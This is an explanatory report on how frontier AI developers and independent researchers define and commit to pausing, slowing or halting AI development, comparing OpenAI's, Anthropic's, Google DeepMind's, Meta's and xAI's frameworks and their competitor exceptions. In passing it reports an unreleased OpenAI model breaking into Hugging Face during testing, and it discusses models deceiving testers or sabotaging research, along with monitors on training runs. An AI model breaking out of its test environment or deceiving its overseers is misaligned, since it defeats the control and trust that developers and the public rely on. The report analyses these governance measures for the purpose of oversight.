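# Pausing and slowing down in AI developers' and independent researchers' plans for safe AGI

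## What it means to pause, slow down or be able to halt

A pause in AI development is a temporary stop to the training, use or release of an AI model. Pauses matter most at frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest capability yet reached, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These companies aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. They and many of their critics think such systems could become dangerous before anyone learns to control them, and one obvious remedy is to stop or slow development.

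Since 2023 a number of AI developers have published safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, that set out which model capabilities call for which safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compares twelve of these documents and lists all but one as containing some kind of pause clause, in which the developer says it will stop or delay training or deployment if a stated condition holds. Researchers outside the companies have written plans for governments to acquire the power to stop AI development and perhaps use it. Both companies and researchers use "pausing" and "slowing down" to describe very different acts, and a company can truthfully announce a pause while most of its research continues.

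### Where work can stop

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts published in February 2026, describes the stages in which a developer builds a model. The first and largest stage of training is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict data from billions or trillions of examples. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a "base model" with broad knowledge. The developer then trains the model further. The most important form of further training here is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model earns rewards for succeeding at tasks, such as solving a mathematical problem or writing a program that works. The developer then combines the model with other software, releases it to staff or customers, and continues to monitor and update it. These stages overlap, since a company may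 well be pretraining one model while giving another its RL training and selling a third.

Stopping one stage therefore leaves much of development running. If a developer stops only pretraining, it can still improve an existing base model through RL. This is a large loophole because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains have come increasingly from later training and from extra computation when models are used, and less from making models bigger. If the developer stops only RL training, it can still pretrain the next base model and run the experiments that researchers use to plan later runs.

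In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, written for the research institute Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated how three companies divided their spending on computing power for research and development. The final training runs of released models took 9.6% of it at OpenAI in 2024, and 12.3% and 22.6% at two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax. The rest went to trial runs, the production of artificial training data, and models that were never released. The estimates have wide margins of error, and OpenAI's figure is two years old. But unless the proportions have changed a great deal, a developer that suspends one named run can continue most of its research.

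Stopping only public release restricts even less, because the company can still use the model internally. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), a legal study, points out that such use can precede a release or replace it. Its updated text adds that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 appear to have been used inside the companies before their public release. Staff can also use an unreleased model to help develop its successor. Researchers use the term recursive self-improvement for AI systems doing the work of building more capable AI systems, and a company where this was well advanced could make rapid progress internally while releasing nothing. A ban on internal use alone would let customers keep using the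 model but prevent the company's researchers from using it in their work.

### Pause, delay, pacing and halt

Pausing means stopping an activity that has already begun, expecting to resume it. Delaying means starting an activity, such as a training run or a release, later than planned.

Pacing means deliberately slowing gains in capability without stopping them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made this distinction in a statement reported by The Free Press Journal in September 2026: "When we talk about 'pacing', we do not mean 'stopping'." AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) uses the term more broadly, to mean moderating when AIs above a given level of capability appear in a given jurisdiction, and includes a temporary stop to all improvement among the possible methods. Altman's narrower sense is better for comparing promises, since a promise to "pace" in his sense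 does not commit a company to ever stopping.

A halt is an enforced stop to a class of AI development across a country or the world. Somebody other than the developer imposes it, including on developers who never agreed to it. It can be brief or very long. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI's) *Summary* of April 2026 distinguishes a short-term pause, which governments might order after an AI disaster, from a moratorium meant to last until people understand the technology far better.

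Three invented cases illustrate the definitions. In the first, a developer finishes a model and finds in tests that it gives too much help with growing a dangerous virus. The company withholds the release for two months while it builds a filter, but continues RL training of the next model. This delays only deployment. The company forgoes two months of revenue from the model, but its capabilities keep growing at the same rate, and the gap between what it has and what the public has seen widens.

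Suppose a company holds its largest RL run until it has better monitoring, while its researchers continue with smaller experiments. This pauses the run, or delays it if it had not begun. Real announcements blur this distinction. In August 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its largest "planned" RL run was on hold; two weeks later, it wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had "restarted" the run. Holding back one run counts as pacing for the company as a whole only if the company's gains slow. The company can use the idle chips for other experiments and apply what it learns to the large run, so it may lose much less time than the length of the hold.

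In the last case, a state orders a stop to all training runs above a certain size in its territory. This is a national halt, and smaller runs, sales of existing models and all work abroad continue. The officials who draft the order also have to decide how to treat companies at different levels of capability. *AI breakout time*, an essay written ahead of the US–China summit of September 2026, observes that a freeze can hold each company where it stands or let laggards catch up with the leader. The leader's lead is the time a rival would need to reach its present capability, and it disappears if the others are allowed to catch up but lasts as long as the freeze if every company is held in place.

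### The six parts of a pause clause

Any pause clause can be read with six questions. What condition brings it into force (the trigger)? What does the developer then do (the action)? To which models and activities does this apply (the scope)? Who decides? When may work restart? And what exceptions are there? Most of these questions come from Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, a proposal of September 2023 under which developers would stop work whenever one of them found a sufficiently dangerous capability in a model. Here is an invented clause with its parts marked:

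> If tests show that one of our models can break into a well-defended computer network without human help *(trigger)*, we will stop RL training *(action)* of that model and every model that shares its base model *(scope)*. Our chief executive will decide whether the test results meet this condition *(who decides)*. We will resume training when an outside auditor confirms that our safeguards blocked every attempted break-in in a new round of tests *(condition for restarting)*. We may continue training that serves only to make the model safer, and we may set this clause aside if a rival releases an equally capable model without comparable safeguards *(exceptions)*.

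In Alaga and Schuett's scheme, test results trigger a pause, so a company that tests late or badly may never have to pause. They regard the danger threshold as one of the most important parts of the scheme and one of the hardest to set. A threshold that is too low would stop expensive work for no good reason, while one that is too high would fail to catch a dangerous model. They do not specify the level.

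The action and the scope are narrow as well. While this clause was in force, the company could pretrain a new base model, let its staff use the dangerous one, and even sell it. Alaga and Schuett would have a developer stop training the model and others like it, releasing them, giving customers full access to similar models already on the market, and publishing related research. They did not settle what makes two models "similar", which would cause many disputes in practice. Real frameworks vary in what must stop. In December 2025, METR found conditions for stopping deployment in nine of the twelve and conditions for stopping development in eight; only six had both.

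The invented clause puts the chief executive in charge of starting the pause and an auditor in charge of ending it. The developers who have joined a scheme could instead decide together, or a regulator could decide for them. Alaga and Schuett suggest a higher bar for restarting than for pausing, with more demanding and more varied tests. Independent plans for a worldwide halt can set the bar higher still. MIRI's full paper, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), requires justified confidence that advanced AI will not cause a catastrophe, and estimates that gaining that confidence will take years or decades.

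The last exception in the invented clause is a competitor exception, which lets a developer loosen its requirements because of what rivals do. Rivals can also be part of the trigger. A company that writes "we will stop if these two competitors stop too" is offering a reciprocal pause, which depends on named others stopping. A unilateral pause has no such condition. Under a reciprocal offer, the company doesn't have to stop until the others do, whereas a company with a competitor exception must stop first and may then find a reason to start again. The invented clause also doesn't specify who judges whether a rival's safeguards are "comparable", and if the chief executive does, the exception could make the requirement to stop ineffective.

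### Intending, promising and being able to stop

Even a clause without loopholes is only a commitment, an undertaking to other people who can hold the company to it. This is different from the intention to stop and from the ability to stop. Suppose the head of a research team has decided that a training run should end if the model starts deceiving its testers, but she has told nobody and has no authority over the machines. Her employer has publicly promised to stop in that event, but its directors privately expect to rewrite the promise before they have to keep it, and they have signed a contract that leaves control of the run to the owner of the data centre. The owner could cut the power in minutes, but he has promised nothing and doesn't want to stop. The run would therefore continue even if the model deceived its testers, because the researcher has only the intention, the company only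 the commitment and the owner only the ability.

Commitments to pause differ in strength. A company that breaks a promise made in a blog post risks embarrassment. A contract adds penalties, though Alaga and Schuett note that a developer could still choose to pay them and keep training. Rival companies that want to bind each other to a pause also face legal risk, because a US court might treat their agreement as an illegal restriction on output. According to an analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that risk varies with how much commitment the arrangement requires.

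A state is able to halt AI development if it has the technical, legal and institutional means to order a halt and check that developers obey. MIRI calls this an "off switch" and distinguishes building it from deciding to use it, because people who disagree about whether to halt could still agree to build the means. Checking is harder than ordering, because a developer can end its own run with a few commands, but an outsider can't tell whether it did, or whether a similar run has begun in another building, without seeing inside. One way to check is to use an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with continuing, employee-like access inside a developer. AI Futures Project thinks that embedded evaluators, backed by government enforcement, should be enough for rules within one country, but that an agreement between states would need verification through hardware.

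A frontier developer can make commitments about its own training runs, its staff's use of its models and its releases, but it cannot make them for rivals or governments. It can also change its commitments, and all twelve frameworks that METR compared have provisions for updates. Independent institutes and researchers, such as MIRI, AI Futures Project, and Alaga and Schuett at the Centre for the Governance of AI, have no frontier training runs to stop. They can work out what a halt should cover and how inspectors would check it, but their plans bind nobody until a company or a government adopts them. A government that adopted one could compel developers in its own territory, but would need other governments' agreement to cover developers elsewhere.

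## Developers' promises to stop under stated conditions

Developers usually promise to stop as part of a broader promise about safeguards. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes the general form, in which a developer commits to having certain protections in place if a model has a certain dangerous capability, and to delaying deployment or development if it needs time to prepare them. The developer therefore has to stop only if its protections aren't ready when they are needed.

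### The OpenAI Charter and the Seoul commitments

OpenAI's earliest promise depends on a rival's progress rather than the state of OpenAI's own models. In its Charter of April 2018, the company wrote that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The Charter gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as an example of close enough, and leaves the details to case-by-case agreements. It does not specify who would judge the rival's values or its chances. If OpenAI makes both judgments itself, it never has to act as long as it distrusts every competitor.

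Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Anthropic, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an international AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each company agreed to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, and promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep risks below them. The promise makes no exception for cases where competitors go ahead. But the commitments are voluntary, and each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether it has crossed them.

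The signatories were to publish their thresholds in safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Shortly before the summit, OpenAI (2025) wrote that it remained committed to its Seoul promises. Anthropic had promised in 2023 to pause on its own if its safeguards fell behind, but it withdrew that promise in February 2026.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* dates to 18 December 2023, limited deployment or development according to a model's level of risk. OpenAI published the second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), on 15 April 2025. It tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It addresses "severe harm", by which OpenAI means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds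 of billions of dollars.

A model reaches the High level if it significantly increases the risk of such harm through an existing route, for example by helping someone with basic technical training make a known biological weapon. It reaches the Critical level if it could open an unprecedented route to such harm. In cybersecurity, one test for Critical is whether a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. In self-improvement, one test is whether AI produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and keeps up that pace for several months.

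A High rating mainly delays release. OpenAI will not deploy the model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but it can continue training under security controls. It can also use the model internally, although a model rated High in cybersecurity needs safeguards against misalignment (the model acting against its developers' intentions) before large-scale internal use. For self-improvement, security controls are the only safeguard listed at High, so OpenAI would need no others for a model that helped each of its researchers as much as a capable research engineer could.

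The actual pause clause applies at the Critical level, where OpenAI says it will "halt further development" until it has "specified" safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Read literally, the halt ends once the company has written its standard down. Other passages require safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development, so a written standard alone should not be enough, but the framework has no separate test for restarting. OpenAI also doesn't define "further development", which could cover one model, every model built on the same base, or all research in that area.

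OpenAI also has discretion over the trigger. It decides whether a model has reached a level using test results and a "holistic" judgment of all the evidence. Outside evaluators test a model only if OpenAI thinks that a deployment warrants it. An independent analysis, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, praises the framework's clearer structure and its attention to misalignment during internal use, but objects that the framework hardly ever specifies how much assurance a safeguard must provide. Very different amounts of evidence could satisfy the phrase "sufficiently minimize".

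OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the tests and makes recommendations. OpenAI's leadership, defined as the chief executive or someone he designates, appoints the group's members and makes all final decisions. It can also act without the group, which OpenAI says cannot "filibuster". The chief executive can therefore accept a risk that the advisers want to avoid. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions, and only the board can reverse them.

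In April 2025 OpenAI had no Critical model and expected to update the framework before it had one. On 1 September 2026 it rated its Astra model Critical in cybersecurity under the existing framework. OpenAI specified safeguards, as the pause clause requires, but it did so in the announcement, a blog post that it could revise without issuing a new framework.

### The competitor exception, step by step

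The 2025 framework allows OpenAI to lower the safeguards it requires in one area of capability if another frontier developer has a High or Critical system without comparable protection. OpenAI's reason is that such a system raises the risk to the world whatever OpenAI does, and limits how much its own safeguards can achieve. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the summary published with it, lists four steps:

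1. **Confirm that the risk landscape has changed.** OpenAI does this itself, and the framework requires it to be rigorous. For ordinary deployments the Safety Advisory Group reviews rivals' models using public evidence of their safeguards. The full text also covers systems that a rival has developed but not released, and there public evidence may be very thin.
2. **Acknowledge the adjustment publicly.** Anyone can read an acknowledgement once OpenAI makes it. An outsider would struggle to discover an adjustment that OpenAI had kept quiet, and the framework sets no deadline for disclosure.
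3. **Judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm.** OpenAI makes this judgment too, and no outside body has to agree.
4. **Stay more protective than the rival.** OpenAI makes the comparison and promises to share information that supports it. Outsiders could check the claim only as far as that information allowed, and they would need similar information from the rival.

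Under the framework's general rules, OpenAI's leadership would take the final decision and the board could reverse it.

Staying more protective than a rival is a weak limit if the rival is careless. Suppose OpenAI's filters stop 99 of every 100 attempts to get help with a biological weapon, and a rival's filters stop 50. OpenAI could weaken its filters until they stopped only 60 and still be more protective. Only its own judgment about overall risk would prevent this, and it could argue that any determined attacker would use the rival's model instead. That argument is sound only if the rival's model is as easy to get and about as capable. A third company could then cite OpenAI's new, lower level to justify weakening its own filters.

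The exception could also shorten a halt. Critical models need safeguards during development, so OpenAI could resume development sooner if it lowered the required level of safeguards. In *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, a Fortune article, Goldman and Kahn (2025) took the change to mean that OpenAI would consider releasing even a Critical model if a rival had already released a similar one. They contrasted this with the earlier version, under which OpenAI would release nothing above "medium" risk. The difference is smaller than their comparison suggests, because the old limit applied to a model's risk after OpenAI had added its safeguards.

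Critics thought the exception would encourage a race. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, told Goldman and Kahn that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, said that competitive pressure governs the company's decisions and that nothing it says about safety is "carved in stone". The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* notes that the new text followed reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews. OpenAI's head of preparedness replied that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance".

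OpenAI presented the last step as its protection against a race to the bottom. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* partly agrees. Its author doesn't trust the company to stay more protective than a rival, but thinks a public promise to do so, with evidence, is better than no promise. The author also thinks the exception could make it easier for OpenAI to admit that its safeguards are inadequate. This seems right about disclosure, because a company under pressure might lower its standards anyway, and the exception at least obliges it to say so.

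OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models when it judges whether ordinary safeguards are sufficient. A rival's carelessness could therefore influence a decision without OpenAI invoking the exception, and the framework does not require OpenAI to acknowledge this publicly.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The other large developers have also written conditions for stopping, but most of these conditions are looser than OpenAI's at the Critical level. The versions described here are from 2025, and later ones may differ.

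Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without further protection. The company sets alert thresholds below these levels so that tests give warning before a model reaches them. Under the February 2025 edition, if available protections are not sufficient, the company's response "may" include putting deployment or further development on hold until they are, so the company could respond in some other way and still comply. Internal governance bodies, such as its AGI Safety Council, approve the response. Google DeepMind also wrote that its adoption of the framework's measures may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones. This competitor exception is broader than OpenAI's, since it could apply to the whole framework and has no procedure for confirmation and disclosure. In September 2025 the company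 extended its safety reviews to some large-scale internal uses of models that could speed up AI research.

Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 has firmer wording. If a model would "uniquely enable" one of the catastrophic scenarios Meta has identified in cybersecurity or in chemical and biological weapons, and Meta cannot reduce the risk, it will stop development and restrict access to a small number of experts. At the next level down, where a model would give significant help but not enough to carry out such a scenario, Meta will not release it. A leadership team makes these decisions. Once a rival sells a model that enables the same attack, Meta's model no longer does so uniquely, and Meta could argue that it need not stop. This would work like a competitor exception, except that Meta would have nothing to announce.

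xAI, in its Risk Management Framework of August 2025, attached numbers to deployment. Its models should answer fewer than one in twenty restricted queries, such as requests for help with biological weapons, and should lie in fewer than half the cases on a particular test of honesty. These figures are easier to check than a phrase like "sufficiently minimize", but they measure how a model behaves in a test and reveal little about what it could do once somebody had got around its safeguards. For emergencies, xAI wrote that it may temporarily shut a system down if running it would materially and unjustifiably raise the chance of a catastrophe. The framework contains no comparable promise to stop training when a model reaches a given capability.

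### Safety cases before training runs

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company had concluded that the document, which mostly dated from 2023, no longer suited its systems. During testing, one of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning training of models at least as capable as its earlier model Sol. The monitors examine every token (the small units of text a model processes), are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and add about 20% to the computing cost.

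eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* asked whether the next framework would make these emergency measures permanent. OpenAI appears not to have published that framework by the end of November. It has a separate document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, but OpenAI describes the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

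In September, according to The Free Press Journal, Altman said that Responsible Scaling Policies and Preparedness Frameworks had served their purpose but focused mainly on deploying finished models, and that companies now needed tools for safe development. He is largely right about OpenAI's High level, but the Critical level explicitly covers development, and the 2025 text already allows tests on a model partway through training. OpenAI therefore already had a rule for dangerous training, though it left out most of the details.

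Altman's replacement for the pause clause is the safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and traces them to industries such as aerospace and nuclear power. Altman said that OpenAI now writes one before any frontier RL run that it expects to raise a model's capabilities meaningfully. Under a pause clause, work continues until somebody shows that a model is dangerous, whereas a safety case requires the training team to argue that the run is safe before it starts.

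OpenAI published safety guidelines for AI training on 28 September 2026. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese report by 卜, describes the procedure. The training team writes a case covering the model's training, containment and live monitoring. A member of another team then looks for holes in the argument and writes a dissent report, and the training team must respond. Senior leaders, including a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the result, and each of them can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. A newly discovered flaw that could invalidate the case, such as a security hole, should trigger a plan to pause every affected run.

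The vetoes would be a substantial change. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the first version, complained that nobody could block a decision to proceed, and proposed requiring approval from each of four groups for risky deployments or continued development. Under the 2025 framework, the Safety Advisory Group still cannot block anything. The chief scientist could now block a run, although OpenAI has not yet settled how a veto fits with the chief executive's power to make all final decisions. The reviewers are also OpenAI employees, though the board's safety committee can see the cases and auditors are to have enough access to verify them.

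By OpenAI's own account of good practice, a frontier RL run should stop if it lacks a safety case, but the company has not yet published a binding rule requiring this. OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured documentation "should be required before continuing" any such run, but called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said it was still working on a framework to codify the practice. Documentation that falls short of a safety case might therefore be enough for a run to continue. According to 卜, OpenAI was also still implementing the guidelines internally. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that they cover only RL training, which leaves out pretraining, internal use and release. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, doubted that the guidelines would be enough,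 but thought that full implementation would put the industry "miles ahead" of where it is now.

By 18 November, OpenAI was describing a wider system of checks in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal deployment, and another before external deployment. A failed review would keep a model in research, where RL training takes place, so these reviews do not decide whether training may continue. OpenAI wrote that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review its determinations.

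OpenAI has also made broader statements about systems that do not yet exist. In *Building standards for the next phase of AI* (21 September), it wrote of fully autonomous recursive self-improvement that "we should not pursue it unless and until it can be done safely", as quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*. In *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November), it wrote that it would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender human control. It also proposed requiring developers to show sufficient safeguards before passing successive capability thresholds, measured partly by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Both posts declare intentions that OpenAI could later turn into a pause clause, but neither sets a threshold or appoints anyone to decide when development must stop.

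The table compares the texts; the entries for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI refer to their 2025 versions.

| Developer and text | Trigger | Action | Who decides | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Charter (2018) | A safety-conscious rival comes close to AGI | Stop competing and assist the rival | Not specified | Details left to case-by-case agreements |
| Sixteen companies, Seoul commitments (2024) | Risks cannot be kept below the company's own thresholds | Do not develop or deploy | Each company | None |
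| OpenAI, High level (2025) | Model significantly increases an existing route to severe harm | Withhold deployment until safeguards are sufficient | Chief executive or delegate; board may reverse | May lower safeguards if a rival lacks comparable ones, after four steps |
| OpenAI, Critical level (2025) | Model could open an unprecedented route to severe harm | Halt further development until safeguards are specified | Chief executive or delegate; board may reverse | Same as for High |
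| OpenAI, safety-case guidelines (2026) | Inadequate case, veto or unanswered priority alert | Do not start, or pause, the RL run | Any senior reviewer; automatic for unanswered alerts | Not yet codified |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | Available protections may not be sufficient for a model that sets off an alert | May put deployment or development on hold | Internal governance bodies | Adoption may depend on what other developers do |
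| Meta, Frontier AI Framework | Model uniquely enables a catastrophic scenario and the risk cannot be reduced | Stop development | Leadership team | None explicit, but a rival's model could remove the trigger |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework | Running a system would unjustifiably raise the chance of catastrophe | May shut the system down temporarily | xAI | Shutdown is optional |

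## How Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause alone

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its 2023 promise to pause alone, mainly, it said, because of how other developers were behaving. The company had not reported any occasion on which the promise forced it to stop. The case therefore shows what happened to a unilateral pause promise as the sacrifice it required came closer, but not how Anthropic would have behaved during a pause.

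The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers nine versions of the policy.

| Version | In force from | Main change affecting pauses |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Promised to pause if safeguards fell behind |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Kept the promise; added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Split that threshold in two; dropped a commitment to define the next level's tests in advance |
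| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Narrowed the range of thieves that security must stop |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Replaced the promise with commitments that depend on competitors |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Added that Anthropic may pause in other cases too; redefined the AI research threshold |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Let an oversight trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |
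| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Made the AI research threshold harder to meet |

### The original promise

In version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to pausing whenever its ability to train more powerful models exceeded its ability to follow its own safety procedures. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described this as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that would keep the risk acceptable.

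The promise to pause applied if a model reached a capability threshold, such as being able to give serious help with a biological weapon, and the safeguards required at that threshold were missing. Anthropic grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3, for example, included filters to block dangerous requests and security against theft of the model. Anthropic (2026) later explained that it had defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to fill them in as it learned more. For the most dangerous models, the promise therefore depended on requirements that Anthropic had largely yet to write.

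The early versions also allowed exceptions in response to what rivals did. Version 1.0 let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent, and only in consultation with governments. By version 2.2, a broader exception in a footnote let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. When the company rewrote the policy in 2026, it described the old one as applying whatever other developers did, which is a fair account of the main commitment but omits the footnote.

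Anthropic came close to some of its thresholds. In May 2025 it activated its ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, without being sure that a model required them. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. Slower studies, including a large laboratory trial, didn't settle the question either, partly because more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Anthropic didn't have to pause, because the safeguards were ready.

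In the same month, Anthropic stopped requiring ASL-3 security to withstand theft by sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that the danger with biological weapons came from large numbers of users getting around the filters, and that the few employees able to steal a model made little difference. This reasoning may well be right, but the company relaxed the standard at about the time it had to meet it.

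The AI research threshold was even harder to judge. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic determined that its Opus 4.6 model had not reached "AI R&D-4", the level at which a model can fully automate entry-level AI research. It added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Had the model crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to explain in writing the main risks of the model pursuing goals of its own and how it had reduced them. Anthropic replaced the whole policy two weeks after this determination.

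### What version 3.0 put in its place

Anthropic gave several reasons for rewriting the policy. Its thresholds had proved too ambiguous to persuade other companies or governments to act, and the political climate in the United States had turned against regulation. One company might also be unable to build the strongest safeguards by itself. A report by RAND, a research organisation, describes security that would stop the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to be sure of complying, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy. It also argued that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace, a claim that needs separate testing.

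Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It does this for four kinds of capability: help with known types of chemical and biological weapons, help with new and far more destructive ones, opportunities for an AI system to commit sabotage with irreversible consequences, and the automation of research.

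The two sets of measures differ most for automated research. Anthropic recommends that any developer at this threshold make a strong argument that nobody, including a major state, will become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing its models. The developer should also show that its own staff, up to the chief executive, could not misuse the models, and that the models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by themselves. Anthropic's own plan is a list of activities that it could complete and still be unable to make the argument it recommends. It will run ambitious security research projects, record all critical AI development work and have AI search the records for threats, assess its models' behaviour systematically, and improve its methods for finding ways around its filters.

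Anthropic expects, but does not guarantee, that it will meet its industry-wide standard for known weapons and for sabotage. It states no such expectation for new weapons. For automated research, it expects only to "lead the industry" in reducing risk, which is a modest aim if other developers do little to reduce it.

The new policy also requires a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a published list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and public policy. Anthropic calls these goals public targets rather than hard commitments, and says it will try not to weaken one just because it can't achieve it. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, one goal from February 2026 was to develop an internal method for finding ways past its weapons filters, at least as effective as the efforts of outsiders who compete for its rewards. The goal was due by 1 January 2027, and Anthropic recorded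 it as complete on 6 October 2026. The Roadmap can therefore lead to real work, but if Anthropic misses a goal, it only has to report that and doesn't have to stop anything.

Risk Reports, due every three to six months, cover Anthropic's public models and its riskier internal ones. In each report, the company must assess the risk that remains after its safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, normally decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to develop or deploy next. If a report covers a model at the automated research threshold and omits information an outside researcher would need to judge the risk, at least one external reviewer must see a nearly complete version and publish comments.

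### When Appendix A requires a delay

Appendix A contains what remains of the pause clause. It describes three situations involving competitors, and Anthropic promises to delay in two of them.

In the first case, Anthropic has developed, or is about to develop, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. It will then delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. A model counts as "highly capable" only if it can automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams, and for now Anthropic tests only for AI research. In version 3.0, the model had to be able to compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. A model could give decisive help with a new pandemic weapon without meeting this definition, and Appendix A would then not oblige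 Anthropic to delay, however far ahead it was.

Anthropic promises to keep delaying only while it believes it has a "significant lead", but it doesn't quantify that lead or define "soon". The standards of proof favour continuing development, because the promise applies only if Anthropic has clear evidence that it is ahead, but lapses as soon as it no longer believes its lead is significant. Much of the relevant evidence would concern rivals' unreleased models, which Anthropic can't inspect. It acknowledges that it will often lack the information and have to use its best judgment.

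The second situation applies when Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors that have a highly capable model, or will soon have one, can make strong arguments that they have contained the risk. Anthropic then promises to match or exceed their overall level of protection, and to delay until it can. A single careless competitor is enough to release it from this promise. The arrangement is close to a reciprocal pause, except that it depends on the rivals' safeguards and doesn't require them to stop.

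In the last situation, a competitor has a much better individual safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost. Anthropic will then make a significant effort to match it but will "not necessarily delay".

Appendix A therefore requires no delay when several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic can continue even if it thinks the industry as a whole is creating a high level of risk. If it justifies this partly by arguing that its models add relatively little to the risk from other companies' models, its Risk Report must compare its safeguards with its competitors', set out the benefits of continuing, and describe its efforts to warn the public and encourage regulation. If that argument is a major reason for the decision, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company, must approve the report. This procedure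 is stricter than the one for OpenAI's competitor exception, which needs no board approval, but Anthropic can now continue because of its competitors without invoking an exception.

### The same model under both versions

Suppose Anthropic is training a model that could double the pace of AI progress. A hostile state could steal the model, and Anthropic can't yet show that the model wouldn't sabotage research. Fixing both problems will take nine months. Assume that version 2.2 requires both fixes and that the nearest rival is ten months behind.

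Under version 2.2, Anthropic stops for nine months and resumes with a lead of one month. Under version 3.0, it also stops at first. But if its directors consider a lead of less than three months insignificant, and the rival keeps working at the same speed, the obligation lapses after about seven months, with two months of safety work unfinished. The promise is weakest towards the end of a long pause because pausing shrinks the lead on which the promise depends.

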